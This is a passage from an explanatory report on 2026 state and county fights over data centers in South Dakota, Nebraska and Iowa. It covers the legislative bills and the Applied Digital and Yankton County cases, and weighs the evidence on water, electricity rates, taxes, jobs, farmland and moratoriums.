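Senator Casey Crabtree, a Republican from Madison, tried to combine a tax exemption with consumer protections in *Senate Bill 235* (2026). The bill exempted data center purchases from sales and use taxes, but it used the same title as SB 135 and much of the same language on water and local control. An amendment removed the tax provisions from the bill's title. The Senate State Affairs Committee stopped two Crabtree bills by 5–4 votes on February 18. Karr said "there can only be one" bill of rights for citizens.

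At that stage, Karr's bill still banned tax exemptions for data centers, and opponents focused on the ban. Karr told legislators that the state could still offer sales tax rebates under its existing program, but he was unsure whether the ban would cover a larger version proposed in SB 239. He removed the ban on the Senate floor, according to *Legislating Data Centers* (2026), a program by the state's public broadcaster, SDPB. SB 135 therefore does not stop a future Legislature from granting tax breaks.

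The last serious attempt was SB 239, which would have extended the rebate program from three years to as many as 30 for large projects in any industry. Supporters argued that the state would otherwise get none of the investment. Opponents, led by Karr and Howard, said the bill would let the state favor some businesses over others.

The Senate rejected SB 239 in a 16–17 vote on February 23, two votes short of the 18 it needed, according to DRG News (2026). The next day, senators voted on whether to reconsider the bill and waited nearly 40 minutes for John Carley, a Republican from Piedmont, whom nobody could find. His vote could have produced a tie. Less than a week earlier, the state Supreme Court had advised that the lieutenant governor could break ties in the Senate, The Dakota Scout (2026) reported. Carley never appeared, and the motion failed 16–17. If it had passed, senators would still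 have had to vote on the bill again.

Two other data center bills also failed. One would have helped developers by exempting large backup generators from state review. The other, HB 1246, would have banned nondisclosure agreements between developers and governments. It passed committee 9–3 but went no further.

### Applied Digital's project in Deuel County

Applied Digital planned a 430 MW campus near Toronto, a small town close to transmission lines and a gas-fired power plant. Roe told SDPB that the county's population had fallen by about half since 1930, when it was around 8,500. He expected the company to spend $300 million to $400 million on buildings, which would bring in at least $5.2 million a year in property tax. Residents expected 150 to 200 permanent jobs paying about $65,000 on average.

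Most of the $5 billion would have gone to other things, chiefly equipment. If $4 billion of it was taxable, each percentage point of sales tax would have cost the company $40 million, nearly eight times the yearly property tax Roe expected. The company would have owed sales tax again each time it replaced its servers. That helps explain why Nick Phillips, an Applied Digital vice president, told senators that the existing three-year rebate was inadequate.

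Residents disagreed about whether the money was worth it. Deb Adkins, who runs the development corporation in nearby Clear Lake, thought the project would support businesses and keep young people in the area. Sheriff Cory Borg did not take a side but wanted to know how the county's volunteer ambulance and fire crews would cope with 1,200 to 1,800 construction workers.

Michelle and Erik Oftedahl, who farm outside Toronto, started a group to oppose the center. They were shocked at how few ordinances the county had. By their account, the commissioners put off writing any because they did not expect the company to come without tax breaks. The commissioners were right, but waiting left the county without rules if the company returned. The argument that local government should handle the matter was not much help to people in the Oftedahls' position.

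Applied Digital canceled a town hall meeting in the county within hours of SB 239's final defeat. On March 13, it told KELO-TV in a statement that the project was "unlikely to go forward", according to the liberal blog Dakota Free Press (2026). In April, Phillips said the company would let its land agreement lapse but might return to South Dakota, depending on the November elections and the supply of power, as Huber (2026) reported in *One data center project ‘unchanged’ while another ‘doesn’t make sense’*. The Legislative Research Council later wrote that the company had decided not to pursue the project, which is slightly more final than Phillips's account. The company does not appear to have publicly revived the plan since.

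Gemini, the developer of the Sioux Falls site, told Huber that the tax vote had not changed its plans for a center of up to 500 MW, though it still needed a tenant. The company was looking at existing state incentives instead.

### The objection that tribes were not consulted

Joseph White Eyes, an organizer for the Indigenous-led nonprofit Honor the Earth, told Thompson that passing the state's new law "without consultation of any tribal government is a slap in our face." The Oceti Sakowin Treaty Council had passed a resolution in December 2025 opposing data centers anywhere in treaty territory, which extends well beyond today's reservations.

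SB 135 gives tribes no specific role. It protects the authority of counties, cities and other "political subdivisions", a category that does not include tribal governments. A tribe would have a say over water only if it counted as a local water provider. The law does not take away any authority that tribes already have on their own land, but that does little to help those who object to projects elsewhere in treaty territory.

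State Senator Red Dawn Foster, who represents Oglala Lakota County, was more positive. She told Thompson she would have preferred a full moratorium but was grateful for the progress on transparency and local input.

### Yankton County's moratorium

Yankton County, across the Missouri River from Nebraska, was soon using the authority that SB 135 protects. Residents filled the room when the county commission first considered a pause on June 16 (Bormann, 2026, *Yankton County Considering Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers*). The commissioners planned to vote on July 7, but Commissioner Wanda Howey-Fox pointed out that they had to publish notice at least ten days ahead, a requirement that SB 135 had not removed (McDonald, 2026, *County Commission Postpones Data Center Discussion*).

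On July 21, after lengthy public comment, the Yankton County commission passed a six-month moratorium on data center permits (Bormann, 2026, *Yankton County Passes Data Center Moratorium*). Hayworth reports in *Yankton County in SD is latest Siouxland county with data center moratorium* that the vote was unanimous and that the pause also covered large cryptocurrency projects. Hayworth described the vote as an agreement in principle, with an ordinance to follow at the next meeting. If the six months run from the July vote, the moratorium will end around January 21, 2027.

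The county's planning and zoning commission began work on permanent rules in August, and the county commission held a first reading of the draft on November 5. Nancy Wenande told the commissioners that the county needed industry to increase its property tax revenue, while Julie Auch wanted protection for power rates. The commissioners sent the draft back so the planners could consider the public's ideas. The revised version will need new first and second readings (Bormann, 2026, *Data Center Ordinance 1st Reading*).

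The two commissions met together on November 12, and the planners are due to continue on December 9. Bormann (2026) reports in *Yankton County Continues Work on Data Center Ordinance* that the draft should return to the county commission in January, which will probably require extending the moratorium. The county started work within three weeks of its vote, but six months has still proved short.

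### The dispute over the research memorandum

Rachel Hale, a staff attorney at the Legislative Research Council, wrote the 17-page memorandum on hyperscale data centers to prepare legislators for the next session. It covers power, water, pollution and other states' laws, and its main recommendation is transparency about the effects of data centers. The council presented a draft to the Legislature's Executive Board on August 26, according to Dakota Free Press' *LRC* (2026).

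When the board took up the memorandum again on November 10, Senator Steve Kolbeck called it "a very opinionated piece" and said some of its sources were "not necessarily factual". Kolbeck, a Republican from Brandon, is an executive at the utility Xcel Energy and a former member of the Public Utilities Commission. He objected particularly to the discussion of electricity rates. Hansen thought the memorandum presented the facts neutrally, and House Majority Leader Scott Odenbach called it "thorough and dispassionate".

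The board accepted the memorandum, though accounts of the vote differ. South Dakota Searchlight reported that Kolbeck was the only member opposed. Dakota Free Press' *Wingnuts Approve of LRC's Issue Memorandum on Data Centers* (2026) cited a KELO report that Senator Jim Mehlhaff also voted no. The South Dakota Legislature's *Committee Agenda* (2026) shows that both men were on the committee that heard SB 232 and SB 135. Mehlhaff had spoken against SB 135's original ban on tax exemptions.

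Kolbeck's complaint is weak for the memorandum's passages on the causes of rising rates, because Hale set out research on both sides, but it is stronger for some other passages. Hale states as fact that developers often work with utilities to lobby for higher rates and that data center jobs are typically low-wage. Both statements rest on the same University of Michigan report, and she could have attributed them in the text, as she did with many other disputed points.

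### Plans for the 2027 session

Healy's proposal may return. In late August, Amanda Potter and Jeff Shelton, two Democratic candidates for the Legislature, announced a pledge on data centers. Signers promised to draft bills before the session to protect residents from the centers' costs and environmental harm. They also promised to oppose tax incentives and refuse the industry's contributions. Heidelberger (2026), in *22 Democratic Candidates Pledge to Fight Data Centers*, counted 22 signers "so far". A few days later, Dakota Broadcasting's *19 Democrats seeking legislative seats sign pledge to seek moratorium* (2026) counted 19 and described the pledge as a promise to seek a one-year pause. It is not clear how many signers won in November.

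A new incentive bill is also possible. Phillips said in April that he suspected he would be back in Pierre, the state capital, in 2027. After the election, Dakota Free Press predicted that the Republican faction it associates with Hansen and Odenbach would have much less power starting in January. Hansen opposed the incentives in 2026, so a weaker faction could improve a new bill's chances, though SB 239 also lost because senators outside the leadership voted against it. Neither side appears to have published a bill yet.

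## The arguments over water, electricity, tax revenue and investment

Speakers at the county hearings repeatedly asked whether a data center would drain local wells, raise electric bills and take good farmland, and whether its taxes and jobs would make up for that. Google announced its complex in Council Bluffs, Iowa, in 2007, and several companies have since built in Sarpy County, Nebraska, so there are years of records to check the answers against. There is much less evidence for the developers' warning that a moratorium drives investment away.

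### Whether data centers recycle their water

State Senator Rita Sanders, who supported LB1261, told Nebraska Public Media that, as she understood it, most data centers use a closed-loop system. She said such a center takes in a large amount of water once and then recycles it, so the water does not go "down the drain" like shower water.

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to remove. An evaporative system removes it by evaporating water, so it needs a constant fresh supply. A closed-loop system circulates the same water or coolant for years and uses chillers to release the heat into the outside air. Some companies combine the two by running a sealed loop past the servers and cooling that loop with evaporative towers outside. A county rule that requires a "closed loop" may therefore save little water unless it also covers the towers.

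Companies report water use either as withdrawal, which is all the water a center takes in, or as consumption, which is the part it does not return to the local supply. The figures below come from Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water*, Cardinal News (2026), Government Technology, and Business Record's *Energy, water use under close watch as data centers expand in Iowa*. Google and Meta reported their own numbers.

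| Site | Period | Gallons withdrawn | Gallons consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Council Bluffs | 2025 | 1.75 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Google, all Nebraska sites | 2025 | Not given | 732 million |
| Google, Papillion | 2024 | 532 million | 417 million |
| Meta, Sarpy County | Each year, 2020–2024 | 27 million to 38 million | Not given |
| Microsoft, five sites in West Des Moines | January–September 2025 | 49 million | Not given |

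Sanders's description does not fit Google's centers. At Council Bluffs and Papillion, Google consumed roughly three-quarters of the water it withdrew. Microsoft also uses evaporative cooling in West Des Moines, while Meta uses both systems in Sarpy County.

Google's data center in Papillion withdrew about 14 times as much water in 2024 as Meta's, also in Sarpy County, did in the year it withdrew the most. Climate cannot explain that gap, but cooling design and the amount of computing probably do. This is why residents in Adams could not work out in April how many irrigation systems would use as much water as one data center.

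Sanders may be right about some newer centers. T5 Data Centers has built only closed-loop systems for the past 10 to 15 years, and Microsoft says its newest designs are also closed-loop. But Google is still building evaporative centers. Permits suggest that its Cedar Rapids site will have more than twice as many cooling towers per building as its similar Omaha site, according to Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* (2026). Nobody seems to publish a count of centers by cooling type, so "most" could still be correct by number, but a county dealing with Google may still get an evaporative center.

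The company's plans for Palo, Iowa, are even larger. At 10 to 14 million gallons of water every day, the data center would use 3.7 to 5.1 billion gallons a year, two to three times what Google withdrew at Council Bluffs in 2025. The yearly total would be lower if the daily figures apply only to hot summer days.

### Saving water by using more electricity

Google argues that evaporative cooling can be better for the environment where water is plentiful, because it uses less electricity (Axios, *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash*, 2026). The company says it cuts a center's energy use by about 10 percent (Quartz, 2026). For a center that would otherwise draw 100 MW, that saves 10 MW, enough to supply about 8,000 households.

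Jonathan Koomey, a researcher who has studied data centers since the 1990s, told Flatwater Free Press that banning evaporative cooling would be a mistake because the technology is changing. He said a ban could increase the industry's electricity use and even its water use. His point about electricity is sound, but an increase in water use looks doubtful where the extra electricity would come from an efficient gas plant.

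A combined-cycle gas plant with evaporative cooling towers consumes roughly 200 gallons of water per megawatt-hour, by a common engineering estimate. Generating 10 megawatts all year would therefore consume about 18 million gallons. Google's Papillion center consumed 417 million gallons in 2024. Even if Papillion were several times larger than 100 MW, a closed-loop system there would probably have used far less water in total, counting the power plant, but more electricity.

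By the same estimate, a large private power plant running at 1,000 MW all year would consume about 1.75 billion gallons of water, as much as Google withdrew at Council Bluffs. Carbon capture, which was part of the proposal in the January documents, would add considerably to that. Dry cooling, which uses air instead of water, would eliminate nearly all of that water use but lower the plant's output on hot days.

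### How much water the region can spare

The data centers use very little water compared with farming. Anthony Schutz, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, calculated that Google's 732 million gallons would irrigate 2,500 to 3,500 acres of corn in central Nebraska. The state has about 9.1 million irrigated acres.

By Schutz's estimate, Google's three Nebraska sites used two to three times as much water per acre as an irrigated cornfield, based on the roughly 1,200 acres the company had bought for them by late 2023. When a data center replaces a rain-fed field, all the water it uses is new demand.

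The statewide comparison is also of little use for judging the supply at any one well. Kyle Hauschild, who manages the Nemaha Natural Resources District, told Flatwater Free Press that there might not be enough water beneath Tenaska's optioned land in Gage County for both a data center and a gas plant. In some other parts of Nebraska, existing users have already claimed all the available water, so a new user generally cannot start until an existing one stops. Omaha's utility, by contrast, can supply about 320 million gallons a day and sells about 98 million.

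Iowa's water supplies are just as uneven. Keith Schilling, the state geologist, called the Missouri River floodplain near Council Bluffs "a pretty good place to use a lot of water" because the river helps to refill 100 feet or more of sand and gravel. Salix is farther north on the same floodplain, which favors the site there, but only a local study could answer the Winnebago Tribe's concern about the aquifer. Groundwater is less abundant in Des Moines.

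In Iowa, any user that takes more than 25,000 gallons of water a day needs a state permit. Wally Taylor of the Sierra Club's Iowa chapter told Business Record that the state grants these permits "like candy" without knowing the condition of its aquifers. The Iowa Department of Natural Resources did not reply to the publication.

In West Des Moines, Microsoft accounts for 2 to 7 percent of the water the utility pumps each month. Lawns and other irrigation take about 40 percent at peak times, and the utility said it would have banned lawn watering in the summer of 2025 with or without data centers.

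Google also points to its work on restoring water supplies. Its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that the company replenished the equivalent of 78 percent of its freshwater consumption in 2025. However, the projects are spread over 97 watersheds, and repairing a leaking pipe in one watershed does not help wells in another.

### How much electricity a large center uses

A 1,000 MW data center would use about as much electricity as all of Nebraska's roughly 800,000 households, based on a rate of 80,000 households per 100 MW. The 3,000 MW version of Google's proposal would use three times as much. KXCV's *Nebraska counties weigh data centers as public power debate grows* reports that, according to the International Energy Agency, the largest AI centers now under construction will each use as much electricity as two million households.

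These comparisons assume that a center runs at full power all the time, but analysts often assume less. At an average of half its capacity, a 1,000 MW center would use as much electricity as 400,000 households. Homes account for only part of Nebraska's electricity use, so even a center constantly drawing the full 1,000 MW would not double the state's demand.

National estimates of data centers' annual electricity use also vary widely, from 91 to 176 terawatt-hours in the memorandum by the South Dakota Legislative Research Council. According to the memorandum, the total could triple by 2028, and gas plants supplied more than 40 percent of it in 2024.

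Governor Pillen said data centers use 11.5 percent of Nebraska's electricity, the second-highest share in the country, and that this had kept other businesses from expanding, Bamer reported. Pillen did not name those businesses. His claim is plausible where a utility has no spare capacity, but data centers' effect on electricity rates is a separate question.

### How a large customer changes other people's bills

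Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has to pay for its power plants and lines however much electricity it sells. It recovers that cost through the price of each kilowatt-hour.

A hypothetical utility has fixed costs of $60 million a year and sells one million megawatt-hours a year, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 6 cents of fixed cost. A data center then starts buying another 500,000 megawatt-hours a year, which is 57 MW around the clock. If the utility can serve it by spending an extra $15 million a year, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 5 cents for all customers. If it has to build a plant and lines that cost $45 million a year, the fixed cost rises to 7 cents. The data center can also raise the prices the utility pays for fuel and wholesale power, and if it closes early, someone has to finish paying for the plant.

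LB1261 and South Dakota's SB 135 both make a data center pay for its own equipment, though in different ways. Such a rule addresses the $45 million but does less about wholesale prices.

So far, data center growth has mostly lowered electricity rates. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that data centers lowered the average residential customer's rates by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, relative to what they would otherwise have been. Companies tend to build where power is cheap, so a simple comparison of states could confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, the researchers used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centers would go.

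The method works only if the old highway plans affect today's power prices only through data centers, once population and income are taken into account. It is hard to be sure of this because highways also attract warehouses and factories. The plans are also a fairly weak predictor of where data centers went, although a statistical test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a rise in rates. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities.

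Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory highlighted Nebraska, North Dakota and New Mexico as states where electricity use grew significantly while prices fell after inflation. E3, an energy consultancy, found no sign that households in Virginia, the world's largest data center market, had subsidized data centers in the past. However, a Georgia Tech working paper found a small average increase in rates in some US counties after the first data center arrived, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026).

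The much larger centers now planned may not have the same effect. Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages could reverse it, which may already have happened in PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia. E3 attributed about half of a sharp rise in the price of reserving power plant capacity there to growing demand. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) also cites PJM as a reason not to rely on the past. Utility Dive (2026) reported that electric rates across the country rose 2.6 percent more than inflation from 2024 to 2025, though that figure does not isolate data centers' contribution.

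The most detailed projection is for Texas. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled 371 announced projects totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, the projects raised the cost of residential electricity by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $175 a year for an average American household. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and transmission charges the rest. When the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents.

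That result gives some support to LB1261's approach of pairing a large customer with its own plant. It also suggests that making data centers pay for their power lines would not solve most of the problem. But Texas households are more exposed to wholesale prices than customers of a public utility that owns most of its plants, and many announced projects will never open.

### What has happened to bills in Omaha

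The Omaha Public Power District serves the Sarpy County data centers, so its experience is the nearest test for the Nebraska counties. OPPD held its general rates flat from 2017 to 2021, while Google and Meta were building there. It then made modest changes before an average increase of 6.3 percent, and for 2026 it proposed these further rises:

| Customers | Average increase for 2026 |
|---|---|
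| Residential | 6 percent, or $7 on a $115 monthly bill |
| Commercial | 3.7 percent |
| Industrial | 8.9 percent |

The largest data centers are among the customers with the larger rate increase. OPPD had opened new power plants, and it charges more of their cost to customers with high, constant demand. OPPD had earlier told customers that revenue from data centers had reduced the need to raise rates.

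Data centers add to the capacity OPPD has to build. The regional grid operator raised the reserve that utilities must hold for winter from 15 percent of their peak demand to 36 percent, so OPPD now needs 136 MW of capacity for every 100 MW of new demand, instead of 115. OPPD acknowledged that data centers increase the capacity it needs, but it also blamed fuel, labor and materials for its rate increases. Its rates were still about 30 percent below the national average.

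Residents who fear that a data center will raise their bills have good reason to ask what the utility would have to build and who would pay for it. The record does not support assuming that bills will rise, but it understates the risk from a customer that could come to use more electricity than the whole city of Lincoln.

### Tax revenue before and after exemptions

Supporters of data centers often quote the taxes a project would owe without exemptions. Counties need to know how much it would actually pay and which government would receive the money.

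Data centers can greatly increase the property tax revenue from land and buildings. In Sarpy County, the property tax on one parcel Meta bought rose almost 35-fold within two years of its conversion from farmland, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Facebook, Google data centers among latest developments transforming Nebraska farmland*. Jacobson wrote that, as he understood it, a school district there had cut its property tax request by 30 percent thanks to data center revenue, even after building a school. Steven Shultz, a land use economist in Omaha, said data centers also cost local governments less than housing because they bring few families who need schools and roads.

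The state's position was worse. The Bureau of Business Research's *Economic and Fiscal Impacts of Sarpy County Data Centers* (2019), a University of Nebraska study for the county's development corporation, estimated four centers' yearly effect on public budgets by subtracting the cost of public services from tax revenue.

| Government | While incentives last | After incentives end |
|---|---|---|
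| State | Loss of $10.0 million | Gain of $3.6 million |
| Local | Gain of $3.8 million | Gain of $6.3 million |
| Combined | Loss of $6.2 million | Gain of $9.9 million |

On those figures, for each year of incentives, the state needs nearly three years without them to recover its losses. Local governments have a net gain from the start. This difference helps explain why a county and a governor might disagree about the same project. The figures are projections, since Meta's center was still under construction in 2019. Much of the revenue would come indirectly from suppliers and workers' spending.

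Nebraska Public Media's *Pillen ends tax incentives for data center developers building in Nebraska* (2026) reports figures from the governor's office showing that data centers received $317 million in state credits from January 2021 to June 2026. The office also counted $15 billion of equipment exempt from personal property tax and valued a 2 percent exemption at $519 million. Two percent of $15 billion is $300 million, so the $519 million may cover several years. Pillen's order ended these benefits for new projects, which should bring the returns from a future center closer to those in the last column of the table.

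The Platte Institute (2026), a free-market policy group, sees a risk that high taxes will send data centers elsewhere. It cites a Tax Foundation estimate that a $1 billion data center in Papillion would owe about $7.9 million in state and local taxes on $33 million of net revenue. Applied Digital's decision in South Dakota suggests that companies may choose places where taxes are lower.

Iowa still offers data centers tax exemptions. Its property tax exemption does not cover land or buildings, according to the Iowa Department of Revenue's *Iowa Data Center Business Property Tax Exemption* (2025), but cities can waive some of that tax. Cedar Rapids gave Google a 20-year, 70 percent exemption worth $56 million on a $576 million project, The Gazette reported. If $56 million is the full value of the exemption, the city and other local governments would collect about $24 million over the 20 years,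 or about $1.2 million a year instead of about $4 million.

Axios' *Iowa gives millions in data center tax breaks* (2025) put the statewide cost of these tax breaks at about $150 million, but that figure is out of date because it comes from a 2022 state report that predates most of the AI building boom.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Union members at the Salix meetings talked mainly about construction, where their case was strong. The Bureau of Business Research estimated that every 10,000 square feet of data center in Sarpy County created 53 job-years across Nebraska (a job-year is one person's work for a year). For Meta's original 2.6-million-square-foot plan, that comes to almost 13,800 job-years, including work at suppliers and at the shops where construction workers spend their wages.

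Once open, the four centers in that study would employ 430 people directly. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated another 1,469 jobs elsewhere in the state, such as at wind farms and local businesses. Flatwater Free Press reported Google's claim to have supported about 13,300 jobs a year in Nebraska, a figure that likewise covers much more than the company's own employees.

Council Bluffs has one of the largest data center workforces. Google's $5.5 billion complex there employs 900 people and has received more than $36 million in tax incentives, according to Axios' *Municipalities weigh economic benefits* (2025). According to an older Google page, *Council Bluffs, Iowa*, the 900 include outside suppliers' workers in roles such as food service and security. Mike Gage, a Nebraska labor leader, told Weissert and Bryan that one older data center in the city still employs about 60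 people.

Expansions add few permanent jobs. When Google planned another $600 million of construction in Council Bluffs in 2022, it committed to 31 jobs paying $28.73 an hour in return for a local property tax break of $16.6 million over 20 years (Business Record's *Google plans $600M data center expansion* (2022)). The tax break comes to about $535,000 per promised job. The Cedar Rapids agreement also promised at least 31 jobs, at about $1.8 million each. Google may hire more people than it promised, but a county can't count on that.

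Peter Orazem, an economist at Iowa State University, told Axios that places that mainly want jobs should compete for other industries, but that a data center may be worth it for places that want future property tax revenue. The Sarpy and Cedar Rapids figures support that advice. For a county with few residents looking for work, a data center's small permanent staff may even be an advantage.

### The loss of farmland

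Judy Stroy, whose family farms near Murdock in Cass County, told Weissert and Bryan that so much land was disappearing each year that "our food source is in trouble." Data centers have taken too little land to threaten the food supply. Nebraska has more than 9 million irrigated acres, and by late 2023 Google and Meta together had bought about 2,100 acres in the state, most of it farmland.

Data centers have changed some neighborhoods much more than others. Farmland in Sarpy and Douglas counties fell by more than 10 percent in a decade, though housing and warehouses account for part of the loss. Mark Norman of the Greater Omaha Chamber argued that the data center sites would have become industrial anyway. That is plausible on the edge of Omaha, but less so in Gage County, where Tenaska held options on more than 1,500 acres and no city was growing toward them.

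Land prices matter to farmers on both sides of the argument. Residents of Cass County said local land usually sells for about $10,000 an acre and that developers sometimes offer four times as much. Stroy conceded that $40,000 an acre would be hard to turn down. In Sarpy County, Google paid about $25 million for 280 acres, or nearly $90,000 an acre.

A neighbor who does not sell gets none of that money. Jane Amerine, who has lived near what is now Meta's Sarpy County site for more than 40 years, told Flatwater Free Press that her family would eventually leave. Shultz thought nearby owners should be "ecstatic" because their land would gain value without a matching rise in taxes, but that gain doesn't help a family that wants to stay on a quiet road rather than sell.

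### Whether a pause drives developers away

Tenaska's representative warned at the Gage County hearing that a pause could signal to businesses "that you're not interested in this type of development", Nebraska Public Media reported.

A delay could matter to Tenaska, which has reserved generating equipment that could be available in late 2028. If Cass County keeps its moratorium until August 2027, a developer would have little more than a year to get a permit, under rules that do not yet exist, before the equipment is ready.

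Logan County Commissioner Jon Hill responded to the concern about uncertainty by telling Nebraska Public Media that the county's pause would last only 12 months. A fixed end date does reduce uncertainty, provided the board doesn't extend it. But Logan County had no known project to lose, so its experience cannot show how a developer with money at stake would react.

No developer is publicly known to have abandoned a site in Nebraska or Iowa because of a county moratorium, or to have said it was waiting for one to end. Weissert and Bryan wrote only that the Cass County pause "might freeze" Tenaska's plans. CyrusOne had not announced a project on its land near Plattsmouth before the vote, so its inactivity since then doesn't show that the pause stopped one. The best-documented departures had other causes. Google turned from Linn County to the city of Palo four months before the county's moratorium,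 and Applied Digital gave up its South Dakota site over taxes. Six weeks after Woodbury County voted for its pause, Google was identified as the customer for a project in Salix on land the pause did not cover.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem because companies rarely announce the places they have ruled out. If a moratorium kept a developer from contacting a county, there would be no record of it. Land records could show whether Tenaska has let its options lapse in the counties that adopted moratoriums, but nobody seems to have published a count since the votes.

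Kearney, Nebraska, is trying to benefit from its neighbors' caution about data centers. The city is in Buffalo County, not Kearney County, which has a moratorium. City officials hope to stand out by welcoming the industry, and in September a developer was poised to replace a 100 MW cryptocurrency mine there with a 368 MW data center campus, according to Gentry (2026), in *Kearney poised to go all in on data centers*. The city had courted data centers for more than a decade, so its efforts predate the moratoriums elsewhere. It was also among the first places in the state to adopt a zoning ordinance for data centers, so the developer had rules to plan around, while most of the paused counties are still writing theirs.
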